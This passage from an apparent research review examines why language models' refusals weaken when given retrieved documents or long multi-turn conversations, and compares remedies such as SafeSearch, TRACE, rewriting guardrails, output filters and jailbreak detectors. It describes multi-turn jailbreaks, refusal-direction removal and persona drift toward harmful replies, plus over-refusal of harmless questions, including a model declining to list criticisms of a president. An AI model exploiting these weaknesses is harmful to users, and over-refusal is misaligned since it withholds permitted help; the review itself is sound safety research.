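A moderate edit restored many refusals, but stronger edits mostly broke the model. The low rates of harmful action at strengths 8 and 12 are therefore weak evidence of safety.

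This is an intervention, but its meaning is less clear than it seems. If R is the schema direction, subtracting it at strength α changes the refusal score by

Δs = −α · cos(R, r)

The cosine is negative for harmful requests, so the edit always raises the refusal score. Any other edit that raised the score might also produce refusals, even if the schema had not caused the problem. Pan and colleagues steered only on harmful requests, so they could not tell whether the model would also refuse harmless ones. A stronger test would include harmless requests and compare this edit with others that raise the refusal score equally.

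Changing the input gives more convincing evidence. In another experiment, models first judged whether a request was safe, with the tools described either in a schema or in plain text. Plain text raised the refusal rate on 176 harmful requests from 6.2% to 72.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.9% to 73.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rate rose less for Gemini 3.1 Flash, from 70.5% to 79.5%, and fell for GPT-5.4 mini, from 66.4% to 57.4%. The format of the tool descriptions clearly matters in the two small open models, but not every current model shows the same effect.

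It is also an explanation of how agents behave, and these requests came with no retrieved documents. Nawal and colleagues' agents had a tool for loading pages whether or not the page was relevant, but their harmfulness scores rose only when it was. If the tool's presence in the input had been enough to weaken refusal, the off-topic pages should have raised scores too, unless the models were declining because they lacked information.

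### One harmless turn barely changes the signal

An extra turn had a much smaller effect on a similar measurement. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for changing how models refuse. The method includes a gate that determines when to intervene by comparing the input with a refusal direction.

Their direction is the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Since both groups are harmful, it should depend less on the subject of a request than Pan and colleagues' direction does. The gate averages the cosine similarity between the input's activation and this direction over all L layers:

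s = (1 / L) · Σ cos(hₗ, vₗ)

where hₗ is the activation at layer l and vₗ is the refusal direction there. The gate opens if *s* is above zero.

Kwon and colleagues took 200 harmful requests and put a harmless question on a related subject, with the model's own reply, before each one. The gate opened for 93.0% of the requests when they stood alone and for 89.5% after the harmless turn, a net drop of seven requests that could be partly chance.

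The test used a Llama 3.1 model, from the same family in which tool specifications badly damaged the other refusal direction. Together, the two results suggest that only some departures from the single-question format do damage. They are not directly comparable, though, because AUROC measures how well scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while the gate only records whether a score is positive. A request whose score fell from 0.30 to 0.01 would still open the gate, so the signal could weaken considerably without changing the percentage.

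The gate also measures activations, so the 89.5% is not a refusal rate. Because the whole harmful request appears in the last message, the test measures the effect of an extra turn and a little accumulated context. Testing dispersed intent would require a last message that seems harmless unless the model connects it with earlier ones.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

Longer conversations could weaken refusal by changing the character the model plays. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training makes it behave by default as a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) measured how far models move from that default.

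To compute the *Assistant Axis*, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the mean for all the roles from the mean for the default assistant. The axis is a direction built in the same way as a refusal direction. A high score on it means that the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant.

The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant persona. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This suggests that the number of turns alone doesn't cause the drift, because the coding conversations were long too.

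The model's position on the axis also depended mostly on what the user had just written and less on accumulated drift, though a user's messages also change as the conversation develops. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

To connect the persona with refusal, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had each model play a role and answer an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question in the second. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with each of 440 harmful questions, for about 1.2 million combinations per model.

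The further a model was from the assistant persona in the first turn, the more often it gave harmful replies in the second. The correlations had a strength of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the persona accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but those playing a demon gave more harmful replies. Distance therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible without determining whether it occurs.

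This correlation could arise even if the axis had no effect of its own, since a role might change both the activations and the willingness to do harm. The researchers therefore also intervened. Whenever an activation *h* fell below a threshold τ along the axis *v*, they moved it back up:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If h · v is already at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. In two models, this adjustment cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that deliberately gave the model a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Movement along the axis is very probably part of why refusal weakens on those prompts.

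The evidence for ordinary conversations is weaker. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the same intervention mitigated this. That behavior resembles the failures OpenAI has described in long conversations. But drift is a less natural explanation in Jamil and Schmitt's test, because its practical questions about medication resemble the requests that kept models in their assistant persona.

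### What each kind of evidence can establish

If replacing one document with another reduces refusals, and nothing else changed, then the replacement caused the reduction. The comparisons of documents and notation follow this design, although some also changed the length or the instruction. They identify what in the input causes refusals to fall, but not the process inside the model.

Evidence about that process is mostly correlational. Refusal scores and refusals both fell when Llama-3.1-8B was used as an agent, and distance from the assistant persona was correlated with harmful replies.

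The two experiments that edited activations go further, but each showed only that an edit can restore safe behaviour under particular conditions. An edit can do this without reversing whatever originally weakened refusal.

For retrieval, experiments that vary the input provide evidence that the topic of the retrieved text affects refusal in some models. They also show that supplying the answer has a large effect, partly because it makes the model more able to help. For conversations, there is good evidence that the user's wording matters, but little evidence that the turns themselves do. Repeated attempts also raise success rates, even when refusal has not weakened.

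### How to test the distribution-shift hypothesis

All of these experiments tested finished models, and outsiders cannot inspect most of those models' safety-training data. The distribution-shift hypothesis is about the training data, so a direct test would have to vary that data. Researchers could train copies of one model to refuse the same harmful requests, using different formats for each copy, then test every copy in every format, including those left out of its training.

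Let U(f | S) be the unsafe-response rate in format *f* for a model whose refusal training covered the set of formats S. The effect of leaving out a format is then

Δ(f) = U(f | S without f) − U(f | S with f)

If the hypothesis is right, Δ should be clearly positive for both retrieval and conversation, and including a format in the refusal training should bring its unsafe rate close to the rate for direct questions. Every copy of the model would need the same number of refusal examples, or the effect of a format could be confused with that of more training. Each copy would also need harmless requests in the same formats, or it might learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains a document.

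A positive Δ alone would not show that the format is the cause, because training with dangerous documents could help even if their content were the whole problem. One copy of the model should therefore learn to refuse harmful requests accompanied by random documents, and another should learn with on-topic documents. The copy trained with random documents should also refuse when the documents are on-topic if the format is the cause, but that training should help much less if the topic is the cause. If training on conversations also improved refusal with documents, variety in the training data would seem to matter more than any particular format.

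The closest evidence comes from a separate work also called *LongSafety* (2024), which introduced safety-training examples for long inputs. Training on them made models significantly safer on long inputs without reducing their general abilities, and the improvement carried over to some degree to other tasks and lengths. This is what the hypothesis predicts when developers add a format to the training. The partial transfer also suggests that refusal training has some effect on inputs unlike its examples. Wei and colleagues' 2023 results for Claude v1.3 suggest a sharper boundary, since that model resisted every role-play attack but answered many encoded requests. A controlled comparison could show how well refusal transfers from one format to another, and whether retrieved documents and conversations are similar enough to direct questions to benefit.

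## What restores refusal, and what does it cost?

Retraining a search agent and screening replies before the user sees them each removed about 90% or more of harmful replies in at least one test. The side effects vary widely. One retrained agent lost no accuracy on trivia questions, while a model trained to resist multi-turn attacks refused almost half of a set of harmless prompts at its strongest setting. None of these studies tested its remedy on both retrieved documents and long conversations, so there is little direct evidence that a remedy for one also works for the other.

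### Rewarding an agent for safe searches

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, rewarding only correct ones. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes the agents more harmful. The study used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. After training for accuracy alone, the larger agent searched more often in response to harmful requests, and more of its searches were unsafe.

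SafeSearch, their alternative, mixes 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful instructions in the same round of training. Ordinary questions still reward a correct answer. For a harmful instruction, leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is

R = 0.5 · (F + 0.01 · Σ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ · vₜ)

F is −1.5 if a judge model labels the final reply unsafe. If the reply is safe, F is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, so a safe alternative scores higher than a bare refusal. The sum runs over the agent's searches, where vₜ is +1 if the judge labels the query in search t safe and −3.5 if it doesn't.

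The table gives unsafe-response rates on three sets of harmful requests: 919 from a mixture of benchmarks, 313 from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and 500 adversarial prompts.

| | Mixed set | StrongREJECT | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| 7B agent trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B agent trained with SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
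| 3B model without search | 29.8% | 31.3% | 87.0% |
| 3B agent trained for accuracy only | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| 3B agent trained with SafeSearch | 14.3% | 15.0% | 48.9% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, SafeSearch reduced unsafe responses by 93% to 99% in the larger agent but only by 45% to 76% in the smaller one. Both agents still ended up safer than the same models without search.

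The reward for safe searches is tiny. Replacing an unsafe query with a safe one changes the sum in the brackets by at most 0.045, whereas replacing an unsafe reply with a safe one that scores 3 for helpfulness changes it by 4.5. Yet the larger agent's unsafe-response rate on the mixed set was 8.9% without the query reward and 2.2% with it. A lucky training run probably doesn't explain the difference, because every positive weight that Zhan and colleagues tried gave better average results than a weight of zero. The reward may work because training attaches it directly to the query rather than to the end of a long output.

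The agent can learn to reply safely without the query reward, however. Rewarding it only for a safe final reply produced unsafe-response rates of 3.0%, 0.2% and 0.3%, but its safe replies were much less helpful. Adding a reward for helpfulness improved the safe replies but brought back some harmful ones, and the query reward then removed most of those.

The agent also became safer by searching less. The 7B agent trained for accuracy searched in response to 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 4.9% (about 15 of 313) after SafeSearch. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the retrained agent handles a dangerous page after retrieving one. A fixed RAG pipeline retrieves documents for every request, so SafeSearch might help less there.

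The larger agent's accuracy on three sets of ordinary trivia questions stayed the same or rose slightly, but these questions are a poor test of over-refusal because they don't resemble harmful requests. The helpfulness of its safe replies to adversarial prompts fell from 2.88 to 2.16. GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the agent may have learned to avoid whatever this judge flags, including anything it flags by mistake.

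### Single-turn training against multi-turn attacks

Training without any conversations might also make a model safer in conversation. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 400 standalone harmful requests for training, each paired with a safe reply to encourage and a harmful reply to discourage. The method assigns credit to earlier words in a reply, not to earlier turns in a conversation.

Suppose a safe reply begins "I cannot". The second word reveals the refusal, although the model starts down that path with the first. To find out which tokens depend on refusal, TRACE compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the refusal direction. For token j of the safe reply,

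rⱼ = log P(token j | original model) − log P(token j | altered copy)

It then passes part of the credit for later tokens back to earlier ones:

Gⱼ = rⱼ + λ · Gⱼ₊₁

where λ is between 0 and 1. If r is 0.6 for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot", and λ is 0.5, then G is 1.0 for "cannot" and 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1 for "I". The first word now counts for more than the second. After further adjustments, training puts more weight on tokens with a high G.

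TRACE trains the model not to produce selected tokens from the harmful reply or likely alternatives to them. It also penalises the size of the training gradient to limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested five models with seven multi-turn attack methods, two that replayed scripted user messages and five that adapted to the model's replies. They counted an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, at different strengths of the gradient penalty. The refusal rates are for harmless prompts from XSTest.

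| | Mean multi-turn attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.87% | 5.48% |
| W-DOOR, an earlier method | 59.28% | 11.75% |
| TRACE, setting 0.01 | 31.32% | 12.15% |
| TRACE, setting 0.05 (default) | 27.14% | 17.23% |
| TRACE, setting 0.1 | 25.61% | 22.93% |
| TRACE, setting 0.2 | 23.63% | 47.52% |

At its weakest setting, TRACE prevented nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 6.67 percentage points. The strongest setting lowered attack success by another 7.69 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by another 35.37. Almost 25 of those 35.37 points came from the last step, from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowered attack success by only 2 points, so a developer would have little reason to choose the strongest setting.

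A general increase in refusals doesn't explain the improvement, because W-DOOR refused almost as many harmless prompts as TRACE did at its weakest setting, yet barely reduced attack success. The training method clearly mattered, since both methods used the same 400 examples as ordinary preference training, which left attack success at 58.91%. All the methods in the comparison trained on single requests, so it is still unclear whether example conversations would have helped more.

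XSTest consists of single prompts, so the table doesn't show how often the trained model refuses harmless requests in a conversation. In one conversation that Li and colleagues print, the model refused to name the most common criticisms of the current president. The judge counted this as a failed attack, so an unnecessary refusal improved the safety score.

Li and colleagues chose their settings for Llama-3.1-8B using the same benchmarks on which they reported its results, which probably makes those results look better than they would on new attacks. The published figures also appear to contain at least one copying error, because each of the seven attacks has the same success rate, to two decimal places, against the untrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The claimed improvement for Qwen-3.5-27B is therefore unreliable. The most persistent attack method, whose conversations typically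 ran to 70 turns, still succeeded 53.96% of the time on average across the five models.

### When single-turn training should transfer

Li and colleagues also derive conditions under which training on single requests must limit harm in conversations:

risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the risk that the untrained model would pose in the conversations the trained model encounters. ρ is the share of this risk that training covers, and Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens in the matching single requests. ε measures how much the probability of those tokens changes between a conversation and its matching request. L is any added risk outside the covered cases.

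Suppose that training covers 80% of the risk, Δ is 2 and L is zero. If ε is 0.5, the risk can be at most

1 − 0.8 × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 0.49

of B. If ε is 1, the exponent is zero and the formula guarantees no reduction at all. Single-turn training is thus certain to help only when it suppresses harmful tokens strongly enough to outweigh the difference between the two formats.

This defines more precisely what it would take to overcome mismatched generalisation. The experiments show lower attack success, but they don't measure ρ, ε or Δ, so they don't show that these conditions hold. B also differs from the untrained model's risk in its own conversations, so even a bound well below B wouldn't prove that training had made the model safer overall.

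### Restating a request before judging it

An operator can turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one instead of changing the model. The Structure Rewriting Guardrail from Broomfield and colleagues does this in three steps.

1. A model restates the input as a plain English request, without answering it.
2. The main model answers the restated request.
3. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input.

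The guardrail relies on the model's existing refusal training. A harmless request needs three rounds of generation instead of one, and Broomfield and colleagues recommend that the restating model be at least as capable as the main one, so the guardrail could add considerable computation.

They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with two kinds of attack that hid harmful instructions in images. Attack success fell from 44% to 6%, and false refusals rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia, reduced attack success to 7% but refused 42% of harmless inputs. The harmless set had only 90 requests, each in two image formats, so the four-point rise in false refusals amounts to about seven inputs and could be partly chance.

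Whether this would protect a conversation depends on what the restatement includes. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, restating only the last message would lose the reason for refusing, which was the user's earlier statement that they planned to treat themselves. Restating the whole conversation might preserve that reason, but only if the restating model treats the statement as still relevant. The image tests don't show whether it would.

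When a prompt includes retrieved documents, the harmful question is usually already in plain English, so there is less to restate. The guardrail would amount to first asking the model the question without the documents. That could work well for a model like Llama-3-8B, which was almost perfectly safe without documents in An and colleagues' experiment, if most of its safe responses were refusals. It would help less with a model that already answers many harmful questions without documents.

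### Filtering pages and replies

An operator can also place a filter at different points in a retrieval pipeline. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 this way with AgentReveal, the framework they used to compare web pages and delivery methods.

Checking the pages before the model saw them did little. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly provide the requested harmful content and 18.8% of those that oppose it. Overall, it left 75% of the pages unflagged. Many of the unflagged pages were safe by ordinary standards, such as those warning against a crime, but such pages can still make a model more compliant. Even a filter that caught every harmful page would therefore solve only part of the problem.

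Zhan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different filter. On the mixed set, 32.4% of their accuracy-trained 7B agent's responses were unsafe. Removing unsafe documents from its search results reduced this only to 31.7%, and blocking unsafe queries reduced it to 30.5%. An and colleagues' data were consistent with this conclusion.

Filtering the replies was much more effective. When Llama Guard 3 screened them, 5.1% of requests still received a harmful reply if the agent fetched a page, compared with 3.6% if it had no page. Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the first rate is 42% higher than the second. Without a filter, the rates in their main experiment were 47.1% and 28.7%. If the two tests covered the same models, the filter removed nearly nine-tenths of the harmful replies and reduced the gap from 18.4 percentage points to 1.5. Having the agent fetch the page in an earlier,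 harmless turn reduced the remaining gap to 0.7 points.

The filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which would be very high for an ordinary product. But the filter received each reply together with a harmful request. If the false positives were harmless replies to such requests, the rate doesn't show how often the filter would block replies to ordinary questions. An operator would have to measure that on normal traffic.

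Nawal and colleagues also had Llama Guard 3 classify the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it flagged only 35.0%, so its decisions depended mainly on the request.

This is a serious weakness when the user conceals the purpose or stated it several messages earlier, because the filter then has only the page to judge. It matters less when the harmful request is in plain view, as in most of the retrieval experiments. The drop to 35.0% also isn't entirely a failure, because an instruction to summarise a warning about fraud may deserve an answer.

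### Guardrails that see the documents

A guardrail can judge a request less accurately when it also sees the retrieved text. She et al. gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful requests, each alone and with five Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding the paragraphs changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

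A newer guardrail wasn't necessarily more reliable. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on requests, the most of any guardrail, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. Of the three Llama Guards, Llama Guard 3 was the most stable on requests but the least stable on replies. Of all five guardrails, GPT-OSS-20B was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on replies. A guardrail that performs well at one point in the pipeline may therefore not do so at another.

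She et al. tried two general remedies, having the guardrail reason more before its verdict and prompting it to account for the added context, but both helped only marginally. A simpler option is to show the guardrail only the user's request and the model's reply, without the documents. This is easy in a fixed pipeline because the operator has the request before adding anything to it.

The result also makes the 86.1% from the joint test harder to interpret, because Llama Guard 3 might have caught more of those pairs if it had been given only the request. A fair test would compare filtering the full pairs with filtering the same requests alone.

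### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A classifier that can't see the earlier parts of a conversation could miss the evidence of harm. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) compared a detector that reads only the latest user message with the same detector reading all the user's messages so far.

The detector first turns text into a list of numbers. Training moves harmful examples closer together and away from harmless ones, and the detector then groups the examples and finds the centre of each group. For a new input, let dₕ be the distance to the nearest harmful centre and d₀ the distance to the nearest harmless one. The harmfulness score is

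p = e^(−dₕ / T) / (e^(−dₕ / T) + e^(−d₀ / T))

where T controls how sharply the score changes with distance. If dₕ is 0.2, d₀ is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the score is about 0.95. The detector flags an input when its score passes a threshold chosen on separate data.

The test data contained encoded requests whose instructions were spread over several user messages, along with harmless conversations in the same format. Reading the full conversation history raised accuracy from 77.23% to 89.29% and reduced false positives from 51.22% to 21.95%.

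Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The test set had 568 harmful conversations and 328 harmless ones, so the reported percentages work out to a drop in false alarms from 168 to 72, but a drop in missed attacks only from 36 to 24. One reason may be that a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 13% of harmless messages would flag about half of all harmless five-message conversations if its errors were independent. A detector that also sees the conversation history can more easily recognise an odd message as part of a harmless exchange.

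Qiu and Li trained the detector and chose its threshold on complete single-turn prompts. Joining the user's messages therefore gives it input close to its training format, much as restating an image in words does for a language model. That suits a request split across messages. It might be less useful in a natural conversation where the purpose changes or depends on the model's replies, since the detector doesn't receive them. Blocking more than a fifth of harmless conversations would also be unacceptable for most products, although about half of the harmless examples were chosen to contain harmful or toxic words.

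*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for longer exchanges. It encodes each turn separately, then uses a smaller component to relate the turns and return to details where needed, which avoids processing the whole conversation as one long text.

On 14,038 conversations, it achieved an F1 score of 0.9394, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tested, with half as many false positives. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

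F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security company, so an independent test would be valuable. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 94% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a million conversations would produce 940 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. Only about 3% of the flagged conversations would be attacks, even if the detector had a high F1 score on a more balanced test set. Such a detector might be useful for selecting conversations to check more closely, but not for blocking users automatically.

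### When documents cause unnecessary refusals

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built the RAGRefuse benchmark to measure this in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It has 2,970 items in six subject areas. Each item combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven texts, which are also harmless or harmful, in varying arrangements. For example, a harmless question about evaluating chest pain might come with two ordinary medical texts and one about faking a medical certificate.

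On the test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B, another 2024 model, refused 4.7%. The Llama model rarely refused when all the texts were harmless and refused more as the number of harmful texts grew. It most often refused questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

In some of these refusals, the model may have lacked the information to answer. The prompt told it to use only the supplied texts, and the harmful texts may not have contained an answer to the harmless question.

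Openly harmful text can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests, while ordinary text on a dangerous subject can make it more likely to answer harmful ones. Filtering out harmful pages might therefore do more to prevent unnecessary refusals than harmful answers.

Maskey and colleagues instead change the model's activations while it writes. They compute

v = mean(h for harmless questions answered) − mean(h for harmless questions refused)

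where h is the average activation in one layer. The answered questions came with harmless texts and the refused ones with some harmful texts. Adding a multiple of v to the activation at each new token moves the model towards answering. This reduced over-refusal from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, or from about 140 of the 263 harmless test questions to about 11. In Qwen1.5-7B, it fell to zero.

Maskey and colleagues claim that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions, so it doesn't show how often the model still refuses harmful ones. The vector v points from refusal towards compliance, so adding it could suppress refusals of harmful requests too, much as removing the refusal direction can. They chose the layer and the strength of the change to maximise direct answers to harmless questions, without penalising settings that also made the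 model answer harmful ones. They made this choice using part of the test set, which could make the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

### What each method was tested on

The remedies are difficult to rank because their tests differ in the requests, the models and the kind of cost they measured.

| Remedy | Tested on | Measured cost | Transfer between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
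| SafeSearch | Agents searching Wikipedia | No loss on trivia for the 7B agent; less helpful replies to adversarial prompts | Not tested |
| TRACE | Seven multi-turn attack methods | 12% to 48% of harmless prompts refused, up from 5% | From single requests to conversations |
| Structure Rewriting Guardrail | Harmful requests in images | False refusals up from 13% to 17% | Not tested in conversations |
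| Llama Guard 3 on replies | Agents with fetched web pages | 21% to 25% false positives | Also worked when the page came in an earlier turn |
| Qiu and Li's detector with full history | Encoded requests split over messages | 22% of harmless conversations flagged | From single prompts to conversations |
| Steering with RAGRefuse | Harmless questions with harmful texts | Effect on harmful requests unknown | Not tested |

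TRACE and Qiu and Li's detector were both trained on single requests but also worked on conversations, which suggests that a remedy for multi-turn attacks doesn't always need multi-turn training data. The detector had the easier test, because it was tried on a fixed set of encoded messages, while many of the attacks on TRACE adapted to the model's replies. Neither result provides much evidence about retrieval, where a long document on the same subject accompanies the request.

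SafeSearch might partly transfer to other formats. If the agent has learned to recognise a harmful request before searching, this could also help when the full request comes late in a conversation. It would be less likely to help when each message looks harmless. Researchers could test this by giving the retrained agent the same harmful requests after several harmless turns. In a separate test, they could put the documents in its input without letting it decide whether to search.

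A filter that checks only the request and the reply should be the easiest remedy to move between retrieval systems, because its input stays much the same whatever the retriever finds. But in a conversation, it would miss any danger that depends on earlier messages. An operator who needs protection in both settings might therefore give the filter the user's earlier messages but not the retrieved documents. None of these studies tested that combination.

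Combining remedies also adds to their costs. If a retrained model refuses 12% of harmless requests and a filter wrongly blocks 17% of the rest, the user fails to get an answer to

1 − 0.88 × 0.83 ≈ 27%

of them. The real figure would be lower if both made mistakes on the same requests, which is likely when alarming words cause the errors. A developer can measure this overlap by running the complete system on harmless requests, including some with retrieved documents and some late in a conversation.
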